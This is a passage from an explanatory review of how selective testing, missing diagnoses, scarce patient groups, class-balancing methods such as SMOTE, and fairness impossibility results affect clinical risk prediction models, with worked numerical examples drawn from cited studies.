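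Racial differences in testing may be fairly small once doctors' reasons for testing are taken into account. *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias* (Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues, 2024) compared emergency visits by Black and White patients at two American teaching hospitals. At the Boston hospital, White patients had a complete blood count in 69.6% of visits and Black patients in 60.5%. After the researchers matched visits on age, sex, main complaint and urgency, the figures were 63.0% and 61.3%. White patients also had more blood cultures, which doctors use to diagnose serious infections, but the gap was only 0.9 percentage points. Black patients were tested more often for troponin, a marker of heart damage, in 19.3% of visits compared with 17.2% for White patients.

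Matching patients on urgency scores could hide some bias if nurses judge the urgency of Black and White patients differently, but matching without the scores gave similar results. A bigger limitation is that only about half of the Black patients' visits in Boston had a match. The researchers also could not calculate how much these gaps would distort a model, because that would require knowing the true diagnoses.

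### How a ranking can reverse

Selective testing can do worse damage than this, even without any difference between groups. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) studied models that read an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, to detect acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart muscle. Some forms of the syndrome produce a characteristic ECG. Others, such as unstable angina, can occur with a normal ECG, but a doctor may still suspect them from the patient's symptoms or blood tests, which the model does not see.

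Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients with normal ECGs have an illness that the ECG cannot show. Doctors test 90 of these 100 patients, because of their symptoms, and 90 of the other 900. The rate of illness is therefore 50% among the tested patients. Among the 820 untested patients, 10 are ill, or about 1%.

In general, let a be the chance of a test for patients with the invisible illness and b the chance for patients without it. Bayes' rule gives

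odds of illness if tested = original odds × a/b

odds of illness if untested = original odds × (1 − a)/(1 − b)

Here the original odds are 1 to 9. Testing multiplies them by 9, which gives even odds, and not testing divides them by 9, which gives 1 to 81.

Now suppose there are also 1,000 patients with abnormal ECGs. The invisible illness is just as common among them, at 10%, and another 30% have an illness that shows on the ECG. Doctors test 90% of these patients because of the abnormal ECG, whatever their symptoms.

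| | Tested | Ill among the tested | Untested | Ill among the untested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal ECG | 180 | 90 (50%) | 820 | 10 (1%) |
| Abnormal ECG | 900 | 360 (40%) | 100 | 40 (40%) |

A model trained on the tested patients would correctly learn that, among them, those with a normal ECG are at higher risk. If it were used on untested patients, it would rank people with a 1% risk above people with a 40% risk. More data from tested patients would only reinforce this ranking.

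In a simulation, Schubert and colleagues confirmed that the reversal occurs only when testing is selective and some illness is undetectable from the model's inputs. They calculated the best possible risk score for tested patients directly from the known probabilities, so a shortage of data could not be the cause. When 70% of cases were undetectable from the inputs and testing was fully targeted, this score had an AUROC of 0.38 among untested patients, which is worse than guessing.

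They then looked for the same pattern in an American emergency department. They trained three ECG models on patients who had undergone cardiac catheterisation, in which a doctor threads a thin tube to the heart to examine its arteries. The label was a stent or bypass operation within ten days. Among catheterised patients, the models had AUROCs of 0.740 to 0.770, which would have given a developer who had data only on these patients little reason to worry.

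Nobody knows which of the untested patients had blocked arteries, so the researchers checked who had a major cardiac event in the following 30 days. The same models had AUROCs of 0.381 to 0.478 for these events, meaning that untested patients with higher scores were less likely to have an event.

These events are an imperfect stand-in for missed disease, because many people with a missed coronary syndrome have no event within 30 days and some events have other causes. The comparison also changes both the patients and the outcome, which makes it harder to tell what caused the drop.

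A second experiment varied the training label. The researchers trained models on patients at a hospital in Chongqing, all of whom had undergone coronary angiography, an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries, and then applied the models to the untested American patients. Models trained to detect three kinds of heart attack had AUROCs of 0.680 to 0.709 for later events. The model trained on unstable angina had an AUROC of 0.310. Of the tenth of patients it scored lowest, 34.3% had an event, compared with 5.7% of the tenth it scored highest. A model trained on all these forms together had an AUROC of 0.517, barely better than chance.

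This is what the theory predicts. However, the unstable angina model also ranked catheterised patients in the wrong order for the same events, with an AUROC of 0.402, so some of the reversal probably comes from the choice of outcome rather than selective testing.

The standard statistical remedy is to give more weight to tested patients who resemble the untested. In the simulation, weights based on the ECG alone left the AUROC at 0.378, while weights that also used the hidden clinical signal raised it to 0.638. But a hospital can calculate those weights only if it recorded what made the doctor suspicious, and often it has not. Training only on the visible illness also gave 0.638 and didn't require knowing why doctors test. However, this approach needs labels that separate the visible forms of a disease from the invisible ones, and the resulting model leaves the invisible cases out of its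 risk estimates.

### Assuming a constant recording rate

Computer scientists study missing diagnoses under the name positive-unlabeled learning. The training data contain some confirmed positives, and everyone else is unlabelled and may be ill or healthy. Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, survey the methods, most of which rest on the assumption that every ill patient has the same chance c of having a record, whatever their features. Then

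P(recorded | x) = c × P(ill | x)

Under this assumption, a model trained on the records already ranks patients correctly, and dividing its predictions by c gives their true risk. The developer still needs to find c, usually from an outside estimate of how common the disease is.

For label bias, the assumption takes for granted what is in dispute, which is whether doctors record the same share of cases in each group. In the previous section's example, two groups each had 200 ill patients per 1,000, and doctors recorded 160 in one and 80 in the other, or 60% of cases overall. Dividing the recorded rates of 16% and 8% by 0.6 gives 27% and 13%, but the true rate is 20% in both groups. The correction gets the average right but still makes illness look twice as common in the first group as in the second.

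Jeong and colleagues used UK Biobank, where volunteers gave blood whether or not a doctor wanted a test, to check whether illness is recorded at a constant rate among people who have it. They sorted people with diabetes-range blood sugar into ten groups by how likely they were to have a diagnosis, given their features. The share with a diagnosis rose from 20% in the lowest group to 98% in the highest. Some of this pattern may reflect the care that follows a diagnosis, but the recording rate was far from constant.

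*Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Teisseyre, Furmańczyk and Mielniczuk, 2024) proposes a way to test, without blood samples, whether the recorded cases are a random sample of all cases. The test first picks out the unlabelled people who most resemble the recorded cases and treats them as the hidden cases. It then checks whether the recorded cases look like a random draw from the two sets combined. The test relies on another assumption, because it takes the true prevalence as given. It could also give the wrong result if undiagnosed patients look different from diagnosed ones, which is a particular concern in a neglected group.

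Some methods let the chance that an illness is recorded vary with the patient's features. This is more realistic, but it brings back the original problem of separating the chance of illness from the chance that it is recorded. Bekker and Davis note that a developer who does not understand how cases get recorded must add further assumptions. One such assumption is that doctors are more likely to record clear-cut cases. A model can then still rank patients by their chance of illness, even if nobody knows the recording rates. The assumption fails if doctors overlook illness in one group when the signs are just as clear as in others.

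### Filling in the missing results

In *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, Chang and Wiens (2024) designed a method for disparate censorship. It uses expectation-maximisation, which alternates between estimating missing values and refitting a model to those estimates.

The method first trains a disease model on tested patients only. A separate model estimates how likely doctors were to test each patient, given the patient's features and group. Tested patients keep their real results, while each untested patient gets the disease model's current estimate, say 30%, as a provisional label. The disease model is then refitted to all patients, with an extra term that lowers the estimates for untested patients. The term lowers them more for patients whom doctors would usually have tested, so patients from a group that doctors seldom test keep more of their estimated risk. The labelling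 and refitting repeat until the estimates settle.

For this to work, the recorded features must include every cause of the disease, and group membership can affect testing but must not affect the disease itself. Doctors must also have tested some patients of every kind, since the method cannot learn about kinds of patients who are never tested. A developer can check this condition by looking for kinds of patients with hardly any tests. But the developer cannot tell from the records whether a cause of the disease is missing from them, and in the ECG example the missing information drove the testing.

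In the main simulation, doctors tested a quarter of the people, and one group was twice as likely to be tested as the other. Counting the untested as healthy gave a median AUROC of 0.657, and the new method raised it to 0.787. Training only on tested patients did slightly better, at 0.815, but its worst gap between the groups, measured as the area between their performance curves, was 0.083, compared with 0.060 for the new method.

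The researchers also tested the method on sepsis detection, using hospital data on 5,301 patients. About 90% had a blood culture, so the researchers treated the recorded diagnoses as true, then hid some according to invented testing policies. In the setting they highlight, the method reached an AUROC of 0.620, close to the 0.633 of a model trained on all the diagnoses. Three of the eight alternatives had a smaller gap between Black and White patients, although one of these ranked patients worse than chance.

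The results are respectable, but the invented policies depended on recorded information, so neither experiment tested the method on doctors who act on something they saw at the bedside and did not write down.

### Adding a known prevalence

*Domain constraints improve risk prediction when outcome data is missing* (Balachandar, Garg and Pierson, 2023) presents a model that accounts for things the doctor saw that are missing from the record. In this model, a patient's risk depends on recorded features plus an unobserved quantity, and the chance of being tested rises with that risk. Balachandar and colleagues point out that, without further constraints, it would be possible that all of the untested patients have the disease or that none of them do.

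They narrow this range by fixing the overall prevalence at a published figure and by assuming that doctors are mostly competent. Under this assumption, a feature affects testing only through its effect on the patient's risk, apart from a few listed exceptions. For example, among women with the same risk of cancer, height should not affect who gets tested.

The researchers tested the model on breast cancer in 54,746 women aged 45 or under in UK Biobank. About half had a mammogram in the following ten years, and 3% of those women were diagnosed. The researchers set the prevalence among all the women at 2%, which implies a rate of roughly 1% among the untested. Without this constraint, the model estimated that breast cancer risk rises with age and then falls, which contradicts what is known about the disease. British screening starts at about 50, so the younger women who had mammograms were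 unusually likely to have cancer. Adding the constraint removed the false decline.

Some of the untested women came back for a later visit, which allowed a partial check. Of those the model had placed in the highest fifth of risk, 4.1% had developed breast cancer, compared with 1.6% in the lowest fifth. The AUROC was 0.63, the same as among tested women and similar to that of established breast cancer scores. These results are encouraging, though women who return for a research visit may differ from those who don't.

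The overall prevalence of an illness reveals little about how its true rate differs between groups. Suppose two groups of equal size have recorded rates of 16% and 8%, and the true rate across both is 20%. The groups' true rates could be 20% and 20%, 24% and 16%, or 32% and 8%. Choosing between these requires either the assumption about doctors' competence or a separate prevalence for each group. Balachandar and colleagues did not apply the competence assumption to race, social deprivation, genetic risk or age, because they had reason to think that each directly affects testing. Published prevalence figures can also omit the undiagnosed cases they are supposed to account for. Cancer statistics, for example, count only diagnosed cancers.

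### Using the stage at diagnosis

If a disease gets steadily worse without treatment, its stage at diagnosis gives another clue to how many cases are undiagnosed. Suppose two groups have the same number of diagnoses, but doctors find the disease early in one group and late in the other. If it advances at the same speed in both, doctors must be taking longer to find it in the second group, so that group must contain more people who are ill and undiagnosed.

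Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues express this reasoning as a hidden Markov model, which describes a process that nobody observes directly. In each period, a patient has no disease, early disease or late disease, and can only stay at that stage or get worse. The probability of a test in each period depends on the stage and on characteristics such as sex or diabetes. The researchers find the probabilities that best fit the recorded tests and diagnoses. They use these to estimate who would have received a diagnosis if doctors had tested everyone as readily as they tested a reference group, and then train an ordinary model on the adjusted outcomes.

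The calculation assumes that tests are perfectly accurate, that the disease progresses equally fast in everyone and that doctors test all groups equally once it reaches the late stage. The assumption of equal progression matters most for fairness, because a diagnosis can come late either because doctors were slow to make it or because the disease progressed quickly. The researchers made this assumption partly because these two causes are hard to tell apart in the data.

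They simulated what happens when these assumptions fail. With ordinary training, the undertested group had 1.34 times as many cases as the model predicted. The correction brought this ratio to 1.01 when every assumption held. When tests missed 10% of early cases and 5% of late ones, the ratio was 1.20, so most of the benefit was lost. The estimated speed of progression was also more than six times too high. When the disease progressed faster in the undertested group, the corrected model predicted too many cases for that group, and the ratio was 0.90.

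The researchers then applied the method to chronic kidney disease in 123,460 UK Biobank participants. In people without diabetes, it improved the ratio of observed to predicted cases from 1.55 to 1.01, where 1 means the totals match. But the "observed" cases included ones that the hidden Markov model had filled in. The ratio therefore shows only that the final model agrees with the filled-in data, which is much weaker evidence than agreement with the patients' actual health would be.

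Better evidence comes from comparing the method's estimates with other research. The method estimated that early disease takes about four years to progress to late disease, in line with published studies. It also estimated that women's odds of having a urine test for kidney disease were 0.69 times men's, which agrees with earlier reports that the disease goes undiagnosed more often in women.

### Testing people at random

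Researchers can avoid most of these assumptions by testing a random sample of patients, including people whom no doctor would have sent for a test. Random selection keeps hidden symptoms from distorting the results. Researchers can then directly estimate how many people in each group have an unrecorded illness, and check whether the assumptions behind a cheaper correction hold at that hospital.

The sample doesn't have to represent everyone equally. Researchers could test 20% of patients with high risk scores and 2% of the rest, then count each tested person in the second group ten times as heavily. The same kind of weighting failed in the ECG simulation, but it works here because the researchers set each patient's chance of being tested and so know it exactly.

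Random testing still depends on the test being accurate in every group, which is not true of pulse oximeters. It also depends on people agreeing to take part. If those who distrust doctors refuse, the sample will miss some of the same people that the records miss.

The main drawback of testing for unrecorded illness is that most tests find nothing. Among UK Biobank participants with no record of diabetes, 0.7% of white and 2.6% of non-white participants had blood sugar in the diabetes range. To find 100 such people, researchers would need to test about 14,000 white participants or 3,800 non-white ones. But even a modest number of measurements can be useful, as with the anaemia models that used blood values for only a tenth of the training participants.

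Researchers can rarely test people at random for a disease if the test is risky. Cardiac catheterisation, for example, is hard to justify in someone with no sign of heart disease. Researchers then have to rely on what happens to patients later, as in the ECG study, or on a safer but less accurate test.

Unrecorded illness is also hard to measure in small groups. If a group makes up 2% of a hospital's patients, a random sample of 10,000 will include about 200 of its members. If 1% of them have the disease but no record of it, the sample will contain about two such cases, far too few to estimate how often doctors miss it. Researchers would have to deliberately test many more people from that group.

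## What happens when some groups of patients are scarce in the data?

Machine learning papers use "imbalanced data" for two different problems: group imbalance, where a dataset has few patients from some group, and class imbalance, where it has few patients with the outcome. If a disease affects 1% of patients, a million records still include 10,000 cases, which is plenty for most models. But if a hospital has treated only 50 people from an ethnic group, a model can learn little about that group from the hospital's records, however common the disease is.

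Having few patients in a group is a bigger problem when the outcome is also uncommon. Diabetes 130-US Hospitals is a public dataset of 101,766 hospital stays that researchers often use to predict readmission within 30 days. *Fair and robust early readmission risk prediction from electronic health records* (Lu and Xu, 2026) divides most of it by race into 76,099 stays by White patients, 19,210 by Black patients, 2,037 by Hispanic patients and 641 by Asian patients. About 11% of stays in the dataset lead to a readmission. At that rate, there would be about 8,500 readmissions of White patients and 72 of Asian patients. A developer who set aside a fifth of the stays for testing would have about 57 readmissions of Asian patients to train on and 14 to test on, so each one the model missed would lower its estimated sensitivity by about 7 percentage points.

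### Who is left out

A hospital has records only on people who reach it, and whether they do depends on where they live and what insurance they have. An insurer's claims data exclude uninsured people, and a person's records end when they change insurer.

Datasets also come from only a few places. MIMIC-III, a widely used intensive-care database, covers one Boston hospital. Agniel and colleagues also studied laboratory tests from Boston, and Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues compared testing rates at two hospitals, one of them in Boston. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) used the MIMIC-III notes of 25,879 adults, of whom 70.8% were White, 8.8% Black, 3.4% Hispanic and 2.2% Asian.

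Image collections are uneven too. Men account for 56.5% of the images in the NIH's public set of 112,120 chest X-rays and about 60% of the 224,316 in CheXpert. Fitzpatrick17k is a collection of skin photographs, and Ceccon and colleagues counted 14% of them as showing dark skin.

Research studies also lose people because taking part is voluntary. Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline (2021), in *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers*, list self-selection, non-response and dropout as common causes, and note that older people are often less likely to join. Entry rules can matter as much. A 2017 competition asked for models that predict lung cancer from scans, but the people scanned were smokers without recent problems such as pneumonia. Dockès and colleagues doubt that the winning model would have been ready for hospitals, because it might mistake another disease for cancer.

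Developers then remove more people when they clean the data. Suppose a model uses ten features, and each is missing for 5% of one group and 10% of another, independently of the others. Keeping only complete records retains 60% of the first group and 35% of the second. If the second group made up 20% of the patients at the start, it makes up 13% afterwards. Fairness studies usually also drop patients with no recorded race, as Lu and Xu did.

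### When more patients help

Chen and colleagues split a group's average error into three parts:

error = noise + bias + variance

Noise is the error that the best possible predictor would still make from these features, because patients with identical records can have different outcomes. Bias is the extra error of a model too rigid to fit the true pattern, such as a straight line fitted to a curve. Variance is the extra error that arises because a model depends on which patients happened to be in the training data. (The parts simply add up for squared error. For misclassification, some of them need weights.) The gap between groups 0 and 1 is then

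gap = |(noise₀ − noise₁) + (bias₀ − bias₁) + (variance₀ − variance₁)|

Each part has its own remedy. More patients reduce variance, a more flexible model reduces bias, and only new measurements reduce noise.

To estimate what more patients would achieve, Chen and colleagues train models on samples of increasing size and fit a curve to each group's error:

error = α × n^(−β) + δ

Here n is the number of patients from the group and δ is the error that would remain with unlimited data. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.5 for both groups. A group with 10,000 patients and a δ of 10% has an error of 11%, and a group with 400 patients and a δ of 12% has an error of 17%. Increasing the smaller group to 10,000 patients lowers its error to 13%. The gap shrinks from 6 percentage points to 2, but adding more patients will not close it.

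The remaining error δ combines bias and noise, which are hard to tell apart. A developer has to try a more flexible model or a new feature and see whether the error falls.

The MIMIC-III notes show that scarcity is often not the main cause of a gap in error rates between groups. Chen and colleagues used the words in notes from the first 48 hours of intensive care to predict death in hospital. Hispanic patients had the lowest error, although they made up 3.4% of the data and White patients were by far the largest group. Hispanic and Black patients had very different error rates despite dying at similar rates (10.3% and 10.9%). Adding training data lowered the error for every group and narrowed some of the gaps, but the improvement seemed to level off. The gaps were concentrated in certain diseases. Among cancer patients, error rates ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups, so better information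 about cancer might help more than adding patients of every kind.

Fitting a separate model to each group can increase error because each model has fewer patients to learn from. When Chen and colleagues tried this in preliminary tests, error rose in both groups.

Some gaps in error between groups will remain even with more patients and better features. Suppose a model gives every patient their exact risk, 5% in one group and 30% in another, and nothing measurable would further separate those who fall ill from those who don't. The average squared error is 0.05 × 0.95, or about 0.05, in the first group and 0.30 × 0.70, or 0.21, in the second. Chen and colleagues prove that when noise differs between groups like this, no model can equalise the errors without new information unless it departs from the best possible predictions, which usually means making predictions worse for the group with the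 lower error.

### Men, women and chest X-rays

The best-known experiment on group imbalance in medicine appears in *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis* (Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues, 2020). The researchers trained neural networks to detect 14 chest conditions using sets of X-rays that were 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% female. They kept the total number of images constant and gave men and women the same number of cases of each condition, so neither dataset size nor base rates could explain the results. They repeated the experiment with 20 random splits of the data.

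Models trained only on men had a lower AUROC for women than models trained only on women, and the reverse held for men. Even when the scarcer sex made up 25% of the training data, its average AUROC was significantly lower than with balanced data. A model trained on equal numbers of men and women did about as well for women as one trained only on women, although its training data included half as many women. The results were similar for three network designs and for both the NIH and CheXpert images.

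Ceccon and colleagues later found a much smaller effect in the same NIH images. The gap in sensitivity between men and women was 1 percentage point with the original training data, 3 points after the researchers removed 80% of the women, and 6 points after they removed all of them. In the skin photographs, removing every image of dark skin widened the gap from 9 to 11 points, an increase that could be due to chance.

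The experiments are compatible, since both found that a model performed worse on women when it was not trained on data from them. But a statistically significant drop in AUROC can be small, and a network trained only on men still detected most of what it would otherwise have detected in women. Models can also perform better on women than on men, as *Higher performance for women than men in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease detection* illustrates.

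### Giving scarce patients more weight

If a developer can't collect more patients from a group, the simplest remedy is to give the existing ones more weight during training. The usual weight is the group's share of the target population divided by its share of the data. Suppose a group supplies 200 of 10,000 records and the developer wants it to have as much influence as everyone else combined. Each patient in the group then gets a weight of 25, and every other patient gets a weight of about 0.51.

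Giving the 200 patients more weight adds no information about them. A standard formula for the effective sample size divides the square of the summed weights by the sum of the squared weights. By this formula, the weighted data are equivalent to about 780 equally weighted patients instead of 10,000, and the model's variance rises accordingly.

Weighting helps mainly when a model is too rigid to fit both groups well at once. Dockès and colleagues trained models to predict which UK Biobank participants smoked, then tested them on people of a different age from those in the training data. Weighting the training data towards the test group's ages improved a linear model but made gradient boosting worse, because gradient boosting was flexible enough to fit both young and old people without weighting.

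Weighting also can't restore a group that is missing altogether, and it assumes that patients with the same features have the same risk inside and outside the dataset. If the sickest patients were too ill to enrol, those who did enrol will have a lower risk than patients with the same features in an ordinary clinic, and weights based on those features will not correct this.

Results on hospital records are mixed. Mateedulsatit and Srisa-An (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating AI Bias in Health Care*, added racial weights and indicators of missing values to a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, and tested it on 20,203 stays from the diabetes dataset. The largest difference between races in the share of patients flagged fell from 21 to 12 percentage points. But sensitivity became less equal, with the ratio of the lowest group's sensitivity to the highest group's falling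 from 0.44 to 0.29. AUROC fell from 0.648 to 0.640. On synthetic insurance claims, the difference in flagging rates grew slightly. The intervals around the sensitivity ratios were wide and overlapping, as expected with so few readmissions in the smallest groups, and the design cannot separate the effect of the weights from that of the missing-value indicators.

### Balancing the outcome

Developers more often try to correct class imbalance. Suppose 500 of 10,000 patients, or 5%, have a disease. Random undersampling keeps all 500 and discards healthy patients until only 500 of those remain. Random oversampling copies ill patients until there are 9,500. The Synthetic Minority Over-sampling Technique (SMOTE) invents new ones instead. It takes an ill patient xᵢ, one of the five most similar ill patients xⱼ and a random number λ between 0 and 1, and adds a patient at

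x_new = xᵢ + λ(xⱼ − xᵢ)

Interpolating between a 50-year-old with a blood pressure of 130 and a 60-year-old with a blood pressure of 150, using a λ of 0.3, produces a synthetic 53-year-old with a blood pressure of 136. The same rule can produce a patient with a value of 0.3 for pregnancy, which should be either 0 or 1, unless the developer treats yes-or-no features separately.

*SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) counted 34,416 works that cite the original SMOTE paper, more than 5,000 of them from 2025. It estimates that 37% of applications balance the whole dataset before splitting it into training and test sets, so synthetic patients derived from the test data end up in the training set. More than 20 studies of preterm birth reported near-perfect results, which fell sharply when other researchers split the data first.

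Even when developers apply it correctly, balancing distorts the predicted risks. It changes the odds of illness in the training data from 1 to 19 into 1 to 1, and a model fitted to those data multiplies each patient's odds to match. With a true prevalence of π,

odds after balancing = true odds × (1 − π)/π

At a prevalence of 5% the multiplier is 19.

| True risk | Predicted risk after balancing |
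|---|---|
| 1% | 16% |
| 5% | 50% |
| 10% | 68% |
| 20% | 83% |

A doctor who treats patients above a predicted risk of 10% would now treat everyone whose true risk exceeds 0.6%. AUROC gives no warning, because the patients stay in the same order. For the same reason, the apparent benefit is available without balancing. A 50% threshold on the balanced model flags the same patients as a 5% threshold on the original one. (For SMOTE the multiplier is approximate, since invented patients differ somewhat from real ones.)

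Balancing cases and non-cases separately within each group can create new unfairness. If the prevalence is 5% in one group and 10% in another, balancing multiplies the predicted odds by 19 in the first group and by 9 in the second. If the model can tell the groups apart, two patients with the same true risk of 10% would then receive predictions of 68% and 50%.

### What the simulations and hospital data found

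van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, tested the three methods on data from 3,369 women with ovarian tumours, about 20% of which were malignant. AUROC was 0.79 to 0.80 with or without balancing. The untouched models were well calibrated, while the balanced ones predicted odds of cancer that were about 3.7 to 4.5 times too high. The formula above gives 4.2.

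At a 50% threshold, the logistic regression trained on the unbalanced data found only 31% of the cancers. Results like this lead developers to balance their data. Lowering the threshold to 19% worked about as well as balancing, with sensitivities of 69% to 75% and false positive rates of 22% to 26% across both approaches. However, at treatment thresholds of 30% or more, using the balanced models' risk estimates would have had a lower net benefit than treating nobody.

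The researchers then simulated 24 scenarios, 2,000 times each. Balancing the data never improved the median AUROC, and undersampling often lowered it because it discards so much data. When 1% of patients had the outcome, the typical model trained on balanced data overstated the odds of it at least 90-fold.

These models were all forms of logistic regression. Intharah and colleagues describe a 2025 simulation study by Carriero and colleagues that extended the result to machine learning, where models without balancing were at least as well calibrated in every scenario. Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, confirmed it on ten clinical datasets with 605,842 patients. The original developers reanalysed several of the datasets. The median change in AUROC was between −0.01 and −0.002, depending on the balancing method. All three methods worsened the Brier score,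 the average squared difference between predicted risk and outcome.

The one exception was in predicting low blood sugar in intensive care, where undersampling raised the AUROC from 0.88 to 0.91 but worsened the Brier score from 0.016 to 0.118. Weaker models may benefit more from resampling. In a benchmark of 104 datasets that Intharah and colleagues review, SMOTE raised the average AUROC of single decision trees from 0.812 to 0.881. The benchmark did not include the stronger tree ensembles that developers now tend to use, and SMOTE did not improve the AUROC of those ensembles in Intharah and colleagues' own tests.

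The problem also affects published clinical models. *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, a 2025 review, describes a suicide model whose developers gave people who died a weight of 124/125 and everyone else a weight of 1/125. Such weights have the same effect as copying patients, so a person with a true risk of 0.8% would get a prediction of about 50%. The readmission models of Mateedulsatit and Srisa-An probably have the same fault, because both versions used weights to balance the outcomes. Their Brier scores were 0.231 and 0.213, worse than the 0.099 that would result from predicting 11% for every patient.

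### Repairing the risks

A developer who knows the multiplier can divide it out. In their simulations, van den Goorbergh and colleagues shifted all of a model's predictions by one constant on the log-odds scale, chosen to fit the original data. This removed the average overestimate in nearly every scenario, but it could not correct predictions that were too extreme at both ends, which SMOTE in particular tended to cause.

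Liu (2026) found in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* that dividing out the multiplier works for undersampling but not for SMOTE, because SMOTE also changes the characteristics of the ill patients in the training data. The alternative is to set aside some real patients and use them to fit a curve from the model's scores to the observed outcomes. In tree-based models on five public datasets, only one of them medical, this reduced the average calibration error after SMOTE from 6.1 to 2.1 percentage points. The average error for models without balancing was 5.2 points.

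Liu concludes that SMOTE's improvement in ranking usually justifies its modest effect on calibration, but the evidence for this is thin. SMOTE raised the average AUROC from 0.850 to 0.867, but it fell to 0.848 after recalibration, partly because the patients set aside for recalibration could not be used for training. The main comparison also lacked a recalibrated model trained on the original data, so it does not show that SMOTE contributed to the final result. As van den Goorbergh and colleagues point out, balancing and then recalibrating is worthwhile only if the final model ranks patients better.

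### Synthetic patients

Newer methods train a generative model on real patient records and use it to generate synthetic ones. Intharah and colleagues found 561 papers that propose such a method, 418 of them published since 2023. Their review includes a 2026 comparison of ten balancing strategies on 13 datasets. The strategies included diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into realistic records. On most of the datasets, leaving the data unbalanced worked about as well as balancing it.

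Results look better when the aim is fairness between groups. Lu and Xu combined a diffusion model with a method for learning patterns that hold across groups. They trained on patients of one race at a time and tested on the other three. Compared with several alternatives, their approach raised AUROC by about 2 percentage points on average and reduced gaps in flagging rates and in error rates by more than a quarter. But the diffusion model was trained on data from only one race each time, so it can't have supplied any information about the others. Hospitals rarely have to train on a single race, and Lu and Xu did not measure calibration.

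A generator trained on 641 hospital stays by Asian patients can draw only on those stays and on data from other patients. The other patients' data may well help if the groups are alike in the relevant respects. Where the groups differ, the synthetic Asian patients will look too much like the majority, and a developer with only those 641 stays has little means of checking for this.

### A representative sample of wrong labels

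Even if a developer overcomes all of these problems and obtains a large sample that matches the population exactly, the labels still come from the same records. If doctors miss more illness in one group than in another, the sample will contain that difference. Chen and colleagues explicitly leave biased labels out of their analysis, and their error curves measure how well a model predicts the recorded label.

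Balancing the data or adding synthetic patients preserves the effect of missed diagnoses. If doctors have diagnosed only 80 of a group's 200 ill patients, oversampling copies those 80 and leaves the other 120 labeled healthy. SMOTE creates patients who resemble the 80 diagnosed ones, and a generative model learns to produce undiagnosed ill patients as often as they occur in the data.

In the NIH X-rays, wrong labels widened the gap in sensitivity between men and women more than missing patients did. When Ceccon and colleagues changed 20% of the women's positive labels to negative, the gap rose from 1 to 9 percentage points. Removing every woman from the training data had raised it to 6.

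They also suggest that when a group's labels are somewhat biased, leaving the group out of the training data may be better for its members. When 20% of the group's positive labels were wrong, the gap in sensitivity was smaller without the group in most of their eight comparisons. However, only one of those differences was clearly larger than its standard deviation, so the evidence for leaving a group out is weak.

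## Why can a model not satisfy every fairness criterion at once?

If a disease is more common in one group than in another, any realistic model will fail some of the fairness criteria, even with accurate labels and plenty of patients from every group. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) recounts how researchers studying educational and employment tests found such conflicts in the 1960s and 1970s.

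The current debate began in 2016 with COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be labelled high-risk. The developer, Northpointe, replied that defendants with the same score reoffended at the same rate, whatever their race. Both claims were correct, and mathematicians soon proved that this conflict was almost unavoidable for such a score.

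### The proof for risk scores

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that a score can meet three fairness conditions at once only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly. The conditions are that the score is calibrated within each group, that ill patients have the same average score in every group, and that healthy patients also have the same average score in every group.

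The proof takes a few lines. If 100 patients have a score of 20% and the score is calibrated, 20 of them are ill, so their scores add up to the number of ill patients. The same is true at every other score. A group's average score therefore equals its base rate p. Let a be the average score of the group's ill patients and b the average score of its healthy ones. Then

p = p·a + (1 − p)·b

which rearranges to

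b = (1 − a) × p/(1 − p)

Suppose a and b are the same in two groups with different base rates. The last factor differs between the groups, so the equation can hold in both only if 1 − a is zero. Then a = 1 and b = 0, which means every ill patient has a score of 100% and every healthy patient a score of 0%.

If two groups have different rates of illness, an imperfect score that is calibrated in both must give either ill patients or healthy patients a different average score in each group. For example, if ill patients average 50% in both groups, healthy patients must average 12.5% in a group where 20% of patients are ill and 5.6% in a group where 10% are ill.

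The theorem assumes only that the outcome is yes or no and that base rates differ between groups. It applies to any score, whether from a doctor or an algorithm, regardless of how the data arose. It holds even if the developer knows the exact risk for every combination of features, so collecting data from more patients does not help. New features can reduce the conflict, but they eliminate it only if they make prediction perfect.

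### The same conflict for flags

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived a similar result for models that either flag a person or don't. The ill patients whom the model flags make up a share p × sensitivity of the whole group. For each of them, the model also flags (1 − PPV)/PPV healthy patients, where PPV is the positive predictive value. Dividing by the share of the group that is healthy, 1 − p, gives the false positive rate:

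false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × sensitivity

If a model has the same sensitivity and PPV in two groups with different base rates, its false positive rate must differ between them. The table shows two ways to set up a model with 80% sensitivity.

| | Base rate | Sensitivity | PPV | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 20% | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| Second group, with equal PPV | 10% | 80% | 50% | 8.9% |
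| Second group, with equal false positive rate | 10% | 80% | 31% | 20% |

In the second row, the model flags 80 ill and 80 healthy people out of 1,000, and those 80 healthy people are 8.9% of the 900 who are healthy. In the third row, it flags 80 ill and 180 healthy people, so only 80 of the 260 flagged people are ill.

A developer could instead keep the PPV at 50% in both groups and lower the first group's false positive rate to 8.9%. By the same formula, sensitivity in the first group would fall from 80% to 36%. Chouldechova found a similar trade-off in the COMPAS data. With equal PPV, lowering Black defendants' false positive rate to that of white defendants would have meant missing about 70% of the Black defendants who reoffended. She suggests that in at least some cases it is best to let PPV differ, for example by using a different threshold for each group.

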